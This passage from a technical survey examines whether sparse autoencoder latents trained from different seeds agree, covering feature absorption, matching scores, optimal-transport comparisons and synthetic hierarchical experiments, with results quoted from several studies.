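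Real absorption may be even harder to detect. In the Gemma 2 example from Chanin and colleagues, the "short" latent's cosine with the "starts with S" direction was only about a fifth of the general latent's. Removing that component would leave a direction whose cosine with the original is at least 0.98. A decoder comparison would therefore score the "short" latent as nearly identical to its counterpart in a run that had not absorbed the word.

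### When different concepts count as one

The three-child example, in which several dictionaries tie because there are too few latents, produces the opposite error. Let run A have one latent for commas and another for full stops and question marks together. Let run B have one latent for full stops and another for commas and question marks. At $t = 1$, the cosine between run A's comma latent and run B's latent for commas and question marks is

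$$\frac{(\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c})\cdot\left(\mathbf{p}+\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{q})\right)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{1.5}} = \frac{1.5}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.866$$

The full-stop latent has the same cosine with run A's shared latent. Pairing the two single-mark latents (0.5) and the two shared latents (0.833) instead gives a lower total, so the best pairing matches a specific latent with a more general one in both cases. PW-MCC is 0.866, and every latent passes the 0.7 threshold. Encoder weights that point the same way as the decoder directions are enough to select the right latent here. With such weights, requiring the encoder and decoder pairings to agree doesn't rule out these matches either.

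The table shows how the cosine changes with the strength of the parent direction.

| Latent in run A | Latent in run B | $t = 0.5$ | $t = 1$ | $t = 1.5$ | $t = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| comma, without the parent direction | comma, with the parent direction | 0.894 | 0.707 | 0.555 | 0.447 |
| comma, with the parent direction | comma and question mark together | 0.775 | 0.866 | 0.920 | 0.949 |
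| comma, with the parent direction | full stop, with the parent direction | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.692 | 0.800 |

A stronger parent direction makes both errors worse. The cosine between the two comma latents in the top row falls, even though they fire on exactly the same tokens. In the bottom row, the comma and full-stop latents never fire together, but their cosine passes 0.7 when $t$ reaches about 1.53. Moving the threshold can't solve this, because at $t = 1$ any threshold low enough to match the two comma latents would also match the comma latent with the latent for two marks. A threshold score can therefore understate or overstate agreement about granularity.

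### Comparing when latents fire

Activation patterns distinguish these cases better. If two latents have the activations $h_j(n)$ and $h_k(n)$ on token $n$, their activation similarity is

$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{\sum_n h_j(n)\,h_k(n)}{\sqrt{\sum_n h_j(n)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_n h_k(n)^2}}$$

The score is 1 for the two comma latents, 0.707 for the comma latent and the latent for two equally common marks, and 0 for the comma and full-stop latents. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that activation similarity and decoder cosine do not constrain each other, even when reconstruction is exact. Two latents can have the same decoder direction but never fire together, for example if one fires on weak occurrences of a concept and the other on strong ones. It is also possible for two latents with orthogonal directions to fire together every time.

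Their method also drops the requirement that each latent have a single partner. It uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving a quantity from one set of places to another at the lowest cost. The quantity here is energy, a latent's average squared activation. Each latent $j$ in run A has a weight $a_j$, its share of the run's total energy, and each latent $k$ in run B has a weight $b_k$. A transport plan $P$ assigns an amount $P_{jk}$ of energy from $j$ to $k$, so that the amounts in each row add up to $a_j$ and those in each column to $b_k$. With the cost $c_{jk} = 2(1-\rho_{jk})$, the chosen plan minimises

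$$\sum_{j,k} P_{jk}\,c_{jk} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, a \otimes b)$$

The first term is the total disagreement between the dictionaries, on a scale from 0 to 2. The second term favours plans that spread each latent's energy over many partners, and $\varepsilon$ sets how strongly. The ratio $P_{jk}/a_j$ is the fraction of latent $j$'s energy that goes to latent $k$.

Suvorikova and colleagues work out the plan for an idealised split, in which one run has a general latent and the other divides its cases among several latents with the same decoder direction. The activation similarity between the general latent and each specific one is the square root of that specific latent's share of the energy. If commas account for 50% of the energy, full stops for 30% and question marks for 20%, the similarities are 0.71, 0.55 and 0.45. Only the comma latent passes a threshold of 0.7, although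 the three specific latents together do exactly what the general one does. The plan assigns them 50%, 30% and 20% of the general latent's energy. The row and column totals alone determine these values, since the general latent is the only source of energy in this idealised case.

The result for absorption does depend on the costs. Take the earlier illustration in which the parent occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with its child on 10%, both at the same strength. The run with separate latents has 80% of its energy in the general latent and 20% in the comma latent. After absorption, the shares are 60% and 40%. With the general latent first and the comma latent second in both runs, the cheapest plan is

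$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The plan assigns a quarter of the general latent's energy (0.2 out of 0.8) to the other run's comma latent. Commas produced exactly that fraction of the general latent's energy, so the plan recovers how much of the general latent the comma latent has absorbed.

This interpretation assumes that the parent and child occur at proportional strengths, that the two latents in each run are the only ones in the comparison, and that $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. In a complete dictionary, all the other latents compete for the same energy. The interpretation also depends on the similarity measure. Suvorikova and colleagues give an example in which the parent and child directions have opposite effects on the model's output. If the cost reflects those effects instead of the activations, the minimum-cost plan no longer recovers the absorbed fraction.

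### Transport between trained dictionaries

Suvorikova and colleagues applied the method to SAEs that differed only in their initial weights. They trained five TopK SAEs for TinyStories-1M, a very small language model. Each SAE had 64 latents, with 16 active on each token. The table gives the average agreement across the ten pairs of SAEs, based on activations measured on 768 stories that mention animals.

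| Measure | Decoder directions | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Mean similarity under the best one-to-one pairing | 0.408 | 0.570 |
| Mean similarity to the nearest neighbour | 0.435 | 0.626 |
| Share of latents with a similarity of at least 0.7 | 1.1% | 30.9% |

Comparing latents by their activations instead of their directions raises the share that match from about 1% to 31%. This is not good evidence of absorption, although absorption could produce such a gap by changing a comma latent's direction without changing when it fires. In these small SAEs, a quarter of the latents are active on every token, so even unrelated latents often fire together, which raises their activation similarity. When Suvorikova and colleagues used ordinary correlations, which subtract each latent's average activation, the mean similarity under the best pairing fell from 0.570 to 0.477.

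Measures based on activations also depend on the text used to compute them. At $\varepsilon = 0.30$, the average transport cost for the same SAEs was 1.028 on stories about animals and 1.054 on stories about family members. (Because of the spreading term, even comparing an SAE with itself gave a transport cost of about 0.38.) When the comparison was extended to 20 seeds, the transport cost was higher on the family stories for all 190 pairs. There was no such consistent difference in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M or TinyStories-33M, which were tested using ten seeds and SAEs with 3,072 latents.

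In these three larger models, much of the disagreement came from latents with little energy. Suvorikova and colleagues trained five SAEs at each of two widths, 3,072 and 6,144, and sorted the latents by energy. The strongest latents, with about half of the energy, accounted for 16–29% of the transport cost. The weakest, with about a tenth of the energy, accounted for 28–40%. The strongest group contained 2 to 16 latents, often for punctuation and function words. Rare child concepts tend to have little energy, so an energy-weighted score gives a missing question-mark latent less weight than PW-MCC does, which counts every latent equally.

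The closest example of a difference in granularity is a pair of latents from the TinyStories-1M SAEs that both fire most on "mom", "dad" and "my". On the family stories, 98.75% of the seed 104 latent's energy was matched to the seed 101 latent, but this made up only 54.76% of the seed 101 latent's energy. The seed 101 latent also seems broader, with 54% of its energy on family words compared with 81% for the other. We would expect this if one run had a more general latent than the other. However, the two matching percentages differ because the seed 101 latent has more energy, and it may fire more often for reasons unrelated to a hierarchy. Suvorikova and colleagues present the pair as an example of partial correspondence and do not identify any latent in a trained SAE as split or absorbed.

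A latent whose energy is spread over several partners hasn't necessarily split. In TinyStories-1M, the average latent's energy was spread over the equivalent of 2.7 partners at $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and 5.7 at $\varepsilon = 0.10$, so part of the spread comes from the choice of $\varepsilon$. Even when an SAE for Pythia-160M was compared with itself at $\varepsilon = 0.10$, only 28–29% of the energy stayed on the same latent.

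### Whether matched latents have the same effect

Another way to judge a match is to remove each latent and compare the effects. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, did this for DINOv2 and SigLIP, two vision models that turn an image into a set of vectors. In each of three settings, Li trained five L1 SAEs from different seeds and sampled 128 latents from each. Li then used the Hungarian algorithm to match each sampled latent, by decoder cosine, with one latent in each of the other four SAEs, giving 2,560 pairs per setting.

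For each pair, Li subtracted one latent's contribution from the activations at the SAE's layer, ran the remaining layers and recorded the change $\delta$ in the model's output. Removing the partner instead gave a change $\delta'$. The error, summed over 500 held-out images, is

$$E = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

A pair passes if $E$ is at most 0.25, meaning the difference between the two effects is at most half the size of the original effect.

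| Setting | Latents per SAE | Pairs that pass | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Share of these that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 512 | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 89% |

The matches are far better than chance. In each setting, none of the 3,200 pairs passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions, and none of 4,608 pairs passed when Li shuffled the partners among trained latents. On 500 new images, the number of passing pairs changed by at most 12 in any setting.

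A threshold of 0.7 on both the encoder and decoder cosines was too lenient. No pair below it passed in these three settings, but 11% to 41% of the pairs above it failed. When Li fitted thresholds to a separate development setting, the best values were 0.96 for the decoder and 0.71 for the encoder. This stricter rule predicted the wrong outcome for 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

Li made fewer errors, 23 to 34 per setting, with a rule that compares what the two latents add at the SAE's own layer. Its error is

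$$1 + r^2 - 2r\gamma\rho$$

where $\gamma$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the activation similarity and $r$ is the size of the partner's activations relative to the original latent's. The same limit of 0.25 applies. One pair that passed this rule repeatedly failed the full test, even on a third set of images, so agreement at the layer does not guarantee the same effect on the output.

The formula implies that the punctuation examples would fail the test. Replacing run A's comma latent with run B's latent for commas and question marks gives an error of 1 at $t = 1$, despite the pair's cosine of 0.866. The two comma latents from the absorption example also fail at $t = 1$, because removing the one that contains the parent direction also removes part of the general concept. This may be why no pair below the 0.7 threshold passed. The test requires latents to add the same vector, so it would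 reject most pairs that share a concept but divide the hierarchy differently.

A general latent can have several rare exceptions in one run and none in the other and still pass the matching test. If it fires on commas in run A but not in run B, the error from replacing run A's latent with run B's is the fraction of the run A latent's energy that comes from commas. The pair passes if that fraction is at most a quarter.

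Li also checked for splits by replacing a latent with several latents from the other SAE. One method took an unweighted sum of up to eight latents, and another fitted a weighted sum of all of them. The weighted sum raised the number of passing pairs only from 304 to 345, from 1,057 to 1,104 and from 1,790 to 1,852, so simple splits, in which several latents together replace one, explain few of the failures. But this comparison could miss many differences in granularity. A specific latent can't be rebuilt from a general one that fires on more inputs. Even in a clean split, each child latent adds its own direction as well as the parent's, so the unweighted sum would pass only if $t$ were at least 2.

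Li could not determine whether passing latents kept the same meaning. In every setting, more than nine in ten sampled latents matched no labelled object category clearly enough to be named. Li also did not look for parent and child concepts among them.

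## Synthetic experiments in which the true concepts are known

Nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts, so matching scores can't show which of two runs is closer to them. In synthetic experiments, researchers choose the true directions themselves, add a few of them together to make each artificial activation, and train SAEs on these activations. They can then measure recovery, which is how closely the latents match the true directions, as well as agreement between runs.

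### Too many latents and too few

Song and colleagues generated the true directions at random and built each activation from a few randomly chosen ones. They used PW-MCC to measure agreement between two runs, and applied the same formula to one run and the true dictionary to measure recovery. The table gives their results for TopK SAEs that use the correct number of active latents.

| Capacity | True concepts | Latents | Recovery | Agreement between runs |
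|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 16 | 16 | 0.97 | about 0.97 |
| Excess | 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Too little | 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

In the matched case, a standard SAE with an L1 penalty reached a recovery of only 0.63. This is weak evidence of learning because the activations have just eight dimensions, and by a rough calculation, 16 random directions would score about 0.6 when paired with the 16 true ones.

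With excess capacity, each run recovers the concepts well, but the runs agree less with each other. Song and colleagues attribute this to selection ambiguity, in which several latents match the same concept well and different runs learn different ones. In a variant with 40 concepts and 160 latents, far more than 40 latents were close to a true direction. The two scores also cover different latents, since recovery counts only the 80 paired with a true concept, while agreement counts all 160. If those 80 matched across runs as well as they match the true concepts, the overall agreement of 0.77 would imply an average similarity of 0.59 for the other 80.

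With spare latents, different runs could represent the same concept family at different levels of detail. One run might represent commas twice, with one latent for $\mathbf{c}$ and another for $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$, while another run might use its spare latent for full stops. The experiment does not test this, because its concepts have no parents.

With too few latents, both recovery and agreement fall. In a version of this test with 20-dimensional activations, recovery was 0.742 and agreement was 0.621, which is not much better than chance. In that space, a random direction's best match among 800 others has a cosine of about 0.67, and two random dictionaries of 80 directions would agree at a little over 0.5. A family with too few latents resembles the earlier example of three punctuation marks and two latents.

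### Common families and rare ones

Real concepts differ greatly in frequency. To imitate this, Song and colleagues divided 800 concepts into ten clusters of 80 and drew all the concepts in an activation from one cluster. Some clusters came up much more often than others, following a Zipf distribution, in which frequency falls as a power of rank. The SAEs again had 80 latents. The number of latents $D_i$ that matched concepts in cluster $i$ roughly followed

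$$D_i = d_{\text{sae}}\,\frac{p_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\beta}}$$

where $d_{\text{sae}}$ is the SAE's width and $p_i$ is the cluster's frequency. The fitted exponent $\beta$ was between 1.26 and 1.46 in four versions of the experiment. At 1.4, a cluster that is twice as common gets about 2.6 times as many latents. In the version where frequency is proportional to one over rank, the formula gives 36 of the 80 latents to the most common cluster, which supplies 34% of the data. The rarest cluster gets fewer than two.

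Dividing $D_i$ by the number of true concepts in the cluster gives its local redundancy factor, which is above one when the cluster has more latents than concepts. Song and colleagues argue that a single SAE can have factors above one in some clusters and below one in others. The ten-cluster experiment can't show this, because it has 80 latents in total and 80 concepts per cluster, so the factor never exceeds one. Even the most common cluster has a factor of only 0.45.

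The larger design could contain both kinds. It has 50,000 clusters of about eight concepts each, with a long tail of very rare ones. If an exponent of 1.4 also held there, an SAE with 1,000 latents would have about 75 latents for the eight concepts in the most common cluster. Only about the twenty most common clusters would have more latents than concepts.

If the same is true of language models, the level of detail could vary between runs for both common and rare concepts, but for different reasons. Punctuation is common, so several latents might fit commas equally well, and each run could keep different ones. Rare beetle names might have only one latent for every ten species, and runs could group the species differently.

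The evidence is better for rare concepts. In the larger design, latents that fired more often were more similar across runs. This relationship was weak with 80 or 160 latents and strong with 10,000. Song and colleagues report no dip in similarity among the most frequent latents, though we might expect one if spare latents made common concepts less consistent. But latents that divide one concept's cases between them would each fire less often, which could hide the effect.

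It is also unclear how closely a cluster resembles a concept family. Concepts in the same cluster tend to occur together, but none of them implies another, and they share no parent direction. When Song and colleagues made all clusters equally common and divided the 800 concepts into 100 clusters instead of one, agreement rose from 0.621 to 0.665, while recovery stayed at about 0.74. Each of the 100 clusters has eight concepts, and each activation also contains eight. Unless the draw allows repeats, every activation from a cluster contains all of its concepts, so an SAE has little basis for telling them apart. The rise in agreement therefore doesn't show that clustering helps SAEs find individual concepts.

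### Concepts that share a plane

Gerasimov and colleagues studied an ambiguity that comes from geometry. They built 32-dimensional synthetic activations from 100 true directions, of which 80 are generic and 20 lie in one two-dimensional plane. Each activation is the sum of eight directions, all with strength one. They trained TopK SAEs from several seeds and counted a latent as reappearing in another run if some latent in that run had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it.

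Latents for the generic directions reappeared almost every time, but latents for directions in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. As a group, the latents for the plane still covered a similar region in different runs, with an overlap clearly above chance. The same pattern held when the researchers changed the dimension of the shared subspace and the number of active directions.

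The uniqueness theorem for dictionaries does not apply here, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent and so violate the spark condition. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that each run can learn a different set of directions within the shared region.

That can't fully explain the low reappearance rate. If a run had four latents spaced 90 degrees apart in a plane, every direction in the plane would be within 45 degrees of one of them. The cosine of 45 degrees is 0.707, so every latent in the plane from another run would count as reappearing. A rate of one quarter suggests that the runs had fewer latents in the plane, or that their latents pointed partly outside it.

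Like these concepts, siblings are similar to one another, because they share the direction $\mathbf{p}$, but they don't usually lie in a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues use effective rank to estimate how many dimensions a set of directions occupies. Twenty directions in a plane have an effective rank of at most 2. Twenty siblings with equally strong parent and child directions, and with child directions orthogonal to one another, have an effective rank of about 17.5. Even if the parent direction is three times as strong, the effective rank is still about 11. Siblings that differ in only a few ways, such as colours that vary in hue and brightness, resemble these concepts more closely.

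A parent with a single child is a closer match, because the separate pair $\{\mathbf{p}, \mathbf{c}\}$ and the absorbed pair $\{\mathbf{p}, \mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}\}$ span the same plane. If one run absorbed commas and another did not, their latents would differ but span the same subspace. We would therefore expect a reproducible subspace if runs absorbed different concepts, but the synthetic model also produces one without any hierarchy.

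Gerasimov and colleagues also tried to recover the true directions in the plane from the SAE's errors. They selected activations on which exactly one unstable latent fired, then added the reconstruction error to that latent's contribution:

$$\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \hat{\mathbf{g}} \approx \mathbf{g}$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{g}}$ is the unstable latent's contribution and $\mathbf{g}$ is the true direction. They sorted the results into clusters, one for each true direction in the plane, and replaced the unstable latents' directions with the cluster averages, which brought the dictionary closer to the true directions. They present the method as a diagnostic because it requires knowing the number of true directions in advance. Retraining the encoder around the new directions did not improve reconstruction.

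When applied to a concept family, this method should find merged siblings but miss absorption. In the earlier example, where full stops and question marks share a latent, adding the error at a full stop gives $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{s}$, the correct activation. An absorbed comma latent leaves no error to add, so the method would return $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$.

Neither Gerasimov et al. nor Song et al. included parent-child dependence in their data. The concepts in the plane also occur independently, so two of them can appear in the same activation, whereas a comma and a full stop cannot. These experiments show that limited capacity and shared geometry can make runs disagree, but they do not test whether a hierarchy can.

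### Data with parents and children

Absorption can occur even when an SAE has as many latents as there are concepts. In the smallest hierarchical experiment, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on four concepts with orthogonal directions in a 50-dimensional space. One concept occurred on 25% of inputs and each of the others on 5%. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four exactly. When one of the rarer concepts could occur only together with the common one, the SAE showed absorption.

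The experiment does not compare seeds, but theory suggests that they would agree, because with one parent and one child there is only one absorption to learn. If each run absorbed the child completely, agreement between runs would be 1, but recovery would be about 0.93, because the child latent's cosine with the true child direction would be 0.707. Song and colleagues found that agreement was in practice a lower bound on recovery. Here, agreement would exceed recovery, because a hierarchy can lead every run to the same error.

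*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) tests SAEs on a larger hierarchy, adapted from one by Bussmann and colleagues. Standard and BatchTopK SAEs both absorbed the parent's direction into the latents for its children. A matching-pursuit SAE recovered the structure both within and between levels. It picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next, so it can choose a child latent for what remains after the parent latent has fired.

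Matching pursuit did less well in *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a much larger benchmark with 768-dimensional activations built from 16,384 concepts. Of these concepts, 10,880 form 128 trees, each with three levels below the root and four children per parent. A child can occur only with its parent, and siblings never occur together. The matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations best but recovered the concepts poorly. Reducing the number of dimensions made the concepts' directions overlap more, which improved these SAEs' reconstruction but worsened their recovery. Their flexible encoder seems to have exploited accidental overlaps between directions.

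The benchmark may encourage absorption because a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's. A single latent that combines the two directions therefore misses less of their variation than it would if their strengths were unrelated.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents from five seeds at each sparsity level. This is the closest existing experiment to a test of granularity across seeds, because the hierarchy is known and only the seed changes within each group of five. For most SAEs, average recovery varied too little between seeds to see in the paper's plots. They also measured how well each latent detects its best-matching concept, using the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms. This score also varied little between seeds for most SAEs.

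Runs with similar average scores can still represent the same parents differently. In the earlier example with three equally common punctuation marks and two latents, the three tied dictionaries have identical average recovery by symmetry, so five runs could choose among them at random and still get the same score. To detect the difference, researchers would have to compare each parent's latents across runs, including which children fail to activate the parent's latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report averages for each setting but not this comparison.

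On this benchmark, SAEs trained from different seeds might differ in which of the most specific concepts they learn. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) assumes that an SAE with 4,096 latents learns roughly the 4,096 most common concepts. The top three levels of the trees contain 2,688 concepts, so an SAE would have latents for all of these parents but only 1,408 of the 8,192 concepts at the lowest level, or about 17%. Concepts just above and below the cutoff have nearly equal frequencies, so different seeds could plausibly include different ones. This remains untested. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the benchmark to check how well other evaluation methods track recovery, but trained only one for each combination of five designs and seven sparsity levels, so no two differed only in seed.

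The synthetic tests by Zhang and colleagues also contain concept families, but the results do not show whether different seeds lead to the same outcome. No published experiment seems to have trained flat SAEs from several seeds on hierarchical synthetic data and checked whether they all split the same parent concept to the same level of detail.

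## Agreement between seeds in SAEs trained on real models

Researchers have compared far more seeds on real language models than on synthetic data. They have measured how many latents recur from run to run, and firing frequencies and automatic explanations give some indication of what those latents track. However, no language-model study has recorded which latents are parents and which are children.

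### How much two runs have in common

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP (the feedforward part of a layer) in Pythia-160M. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens of the Pile, Pythia's training dataset. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. The same matching rule gave the 30% figure for Llama 3 8B, where the SAEs had four times as many latents.

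Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, for a total of nine. On average, about 35% of a run's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of having a counterpart in each of the other runs, independently, only about 1% ($0.58^8$) would have none in all eight. So some latents must recur in most runs and others almost never. When they fitted a curve to the share of latents found in only one run, the best fit levelled off above zero as the number of seeds grew, which suggests that some latents would still have no counterpart after many more runs.

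A choice between a few equally good levels of detail would not produce so many latents that appear in only one run. In the earlier example where each run gives one of three punctuation marks its own latent, the chance that none of eight other runs has a latent for the same mark as the first run is $(2/3)^8$, or about 4%. Granularity could account for the 35% only if many families could be divided in many ways, as in the example with ten children and 34,105 tied dictionaries.

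Song and colleagues report a PW-MCC of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on the same language model, which looks like much better agreement. Their SAEs had 16,384 latents and were trained on the residual stream at layer 8. The residual stream is the running vector that each layer adds to. The researchers trained three runs for each setting on 500 million tokens.

The results don't conflict, because 30% and 42% are shares of latents that pass a threshold, while 0.80 is an average similarity. In the first two Pythia runs of Paulo and Belrose, the average similarity was 0.72 for latents that had the same partner in the encoder and decoder pairings, and 0.33 for the others. At least 42% of latents were in the first group, because a latent must have the same partner in both pairings to count as shared. The overall average is therefore between about 0.49 and 0.72, even though the runs shared only 42% of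 their latents.

The rest of the gap probably comes from the settings. Song and colleagues' SAEs were half as wide, and Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as width increases. Song and colleagues also tried a range of settings for each type of SAE and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC, so 0.80 is closer to their best result than to a typical one. The difference in training length should have narrowed the gap, because Paulo and Belrose used 16 times as many tokens and found that longer training increases agreement.

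Song and colleagues also checked whether matched latents have similar meanings. They generated an explanation for each latent and asked a language model to rate the similarity of the two explanations in each pair from 1 to 10. Pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.58, which made up 83% of the total, averaged 8.3 in a sample of 20. Pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, and those below 0.11 averaged 1.7. A parent paired with one of its children might well get a middling rating, since "punctuation marks" and "commas" are related but different. The ratings don't distinguish such pairs from pairs that are loosely related in some other way.

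### How often a latent reappears

With enough seeds, researchers can measure agreement for each latent separately. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active on each token. All the runs saw the same activations in the same order. For each latent $i$ in one run, they estimated a reappearance probability, the share of the other $N = 95$ runs that contain a similar latent:

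$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j\,\cos\left(\mathbf{a}_i, \mathbf{a}^{(k)}_j\right) \ge 0.7\right\}$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, $\mathbf{a}^{(k)}_j$ is the direction of latent $j$ in run $k$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The rule does not use the encoder and lets several latents match the same one, so it is more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's rule.

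The average probability that a latent reappeared in a run was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if this probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. By this definition, 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. The remaining 38% must have reappeared in roughly 60% of runs on average.

We would expect this middle group to include concepts that runs represent in one of two or three ways. Suppose 60% of runs absorb commas and the rest keep separate punctuation and comma latents. If the parent direction is slightly stronger than the child direction, the similarity between the two versions of the comma latent falls below the 0.7 threshold, so the absorbed version would have a reappearance probability of about 0.6. Gerasimov and colleagues concentrate on the two extremes and do not examine this group for hierarchies.

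A stable latent doesn't guarantee a fixed level of detail either. In the three-child example, a latent for commas alone has a cosine of 0.866 with a latent for commas and question marks together. The comma latent would count as reappearing in every run, even though commas share a latent with another mark in two thirds of the runs.

### The effects of SAE type, training and width

The type of SAE has a large effect on agreement. The table gives results from Gerasimov and colleagues for SAEs with 16,384 latents, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate firing threshold for each latent.

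| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

L1 SAEs agree most across seeds but reconstruct the activations less accurately than TopK SAEs with a similar number of active latents. Worse reconstruction does not fully explain the higher agreement, because the L1 SAE with 91 active latents and the TopK SAE with 32 have nearly the same explained variance but differ in stability. Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement between L1 SAEs than between TopK SAEs on GPT-2. They suggest that TopK training may have more local optima because the activation function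 is discontinuous, so a small change in the weights can abruptly switch a latent on or off.

L1 runs might also agree because the L1 penalty consistently favours absorption, leading them all to absorb the same children. High agreement would then not mean that the runs had found the right level of detail.

Song and colleagues found the opposite order on Pythia-160M, where TopK and BatchTopK SAEs had the highest PW-MCC and standard L1 SAEs scored lower. Many latents in their L1 SAEs rarely fired, which lowered the average. Gerasimov and colleagues added a training term that reactivates inactive latents, which may explain some of the difference.

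Longer training reduces the disagreement but doesn't eliminate it. Gerasimov and colleagues trained the TopK SAEs with 64 active latents on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. With more training, the share of unstable latents fell, then levelled off at about 8%. The share of stable latents was still rising at 10 billion tokens, but increasingly slowly. Unfinished training may therefore explain some of the latents in the middle group, but it probably doesn't explain the latents that almost never recur.

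A control experiment shows that the stable latents depend on what GPT-2 has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same kind of SAE on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply and most latents were unstable.

The effect of width is less consistent. Wider dictionaries tend to split general concepts into more specific ones, so if specific concepts were always less reproducible, agreement should fall as width increases. Paulo and Belrose found that it did on Pythia-160M. Gerasimov and colleagues compared TopK SAEs with 16,384 and 65,536 latents at three layers each of GPT-2, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. At the larger width, the stable share was lower in seven of the nine cases, but the unstable share was higher in only five.

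Individual results vary widely. At layer 7 of Pythia, the unstable share rose from 6% to 47%, while at layer 4 of GPT-2 it fell from 22% to 9%. The more lenient matching rule may explain some of the difference from Paulo and Belrose, since a wider dictionary gives each latent more possible matches. Even so, the results do not support a general rule that more detailed dictionaries agree less.

### What stable and unstable latents respond to

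Paulo and Belrose asked a language model to explain each latent, then scored the explanation by how accurately a model could use it to tell texts that activate the latent from texts that don't. Explanations of latents found in more runs scored higher on average.

One exception is a latent without a close counterpart that fires on definite articles and other words common in formal and legal language, with an explanation score of 0.91. Its assigned partner in the other run fires on punctuation and short connecting words, with a similarity of only 0.27. The first latent looks like a child concept, since a definite article in a legal document is a special case of a definite article. But narrow concepts can also recur across runs, as with a latent for adverbs of frequency, such as "often" and "sometimes", which had a counterpart with a similarity of 0.97. Paulo and Belrose selected these examples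 for the quality of their explanations, so the examples don't show how common narrow concepts are among latents with or without close counterparts.

Gerasimov and colleagues compared explanations on a larger scale, using only those that scored above 0.7. The table gives the share of explanations that contain each word.

| Word in the explanation | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|
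| "substring" | 38.9% | 11.3% |
| "starting" | 27.6% | 5.2% |
| "letter" | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| "phrase" | 4.1% | 32.0% |
| "construction" | 0.8% | 6.0% |

Typical unstable latents respond to words that begin with "Tor" or "wr". Stable ones respond to, for example, reflexive pronouns or references to earlier text ("as described above"). The difference is clear enough that GPT-5, after seeing 100 labelled examples, correctly classified 88 of 100 other latents as stable or unstable from their explanations alone.

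The stable group includes latents for single words and close synonyms as well as for broad concepts that many words can express, so specificity does not separate it from the unstable group, which includes latents for punctuation and formatting. A latent for "Tor" is more specific than one for words that begin with "T", but more general than one for "Toronto". Spelling has many such intermediate levels, and each run may have room for only some of them. Granularity could plausibly depend on the seed in this way, but testing this would require grouping the latents into families of prefixes and comparing the families across runs.

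To measure how much stable and unstable latents matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set some of each to zero and recorded how much the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions worsened. Unstable latents fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents still had little effect, and did much less damage than removing the stable ones. An absorbed child should have a relatively large effect each time it fires, because it carries the parent's direction as well as its own. This gives some reason to doubt that most unstable latents are strongly absorbed children.

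Together, the unstable latents have an effective rank of 0.59 to 0.65 times the 768 dimensions of activation space, compared with about 0.80 times for equally large sets of stable latents. The main directions that Gerasimov and colleagues extracted from one run's unstable latents also described the unstable latents of other runs well. A simple classifier identified unstable latents from their decoder directions with an F1 score of about 0.7, compared with about 0.2 for labelling every latent as unstable. It did almost as well on a run it had not been trained on.

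However, an effective rank of 0.6 corresponds to more than 450 dimensions, so the region is large enough for many concept families. Two runs could divide the same families differently within this region or represent different families. The overlap between regions doesn't distinguish these possibilities.

### Combining the latents of several runs

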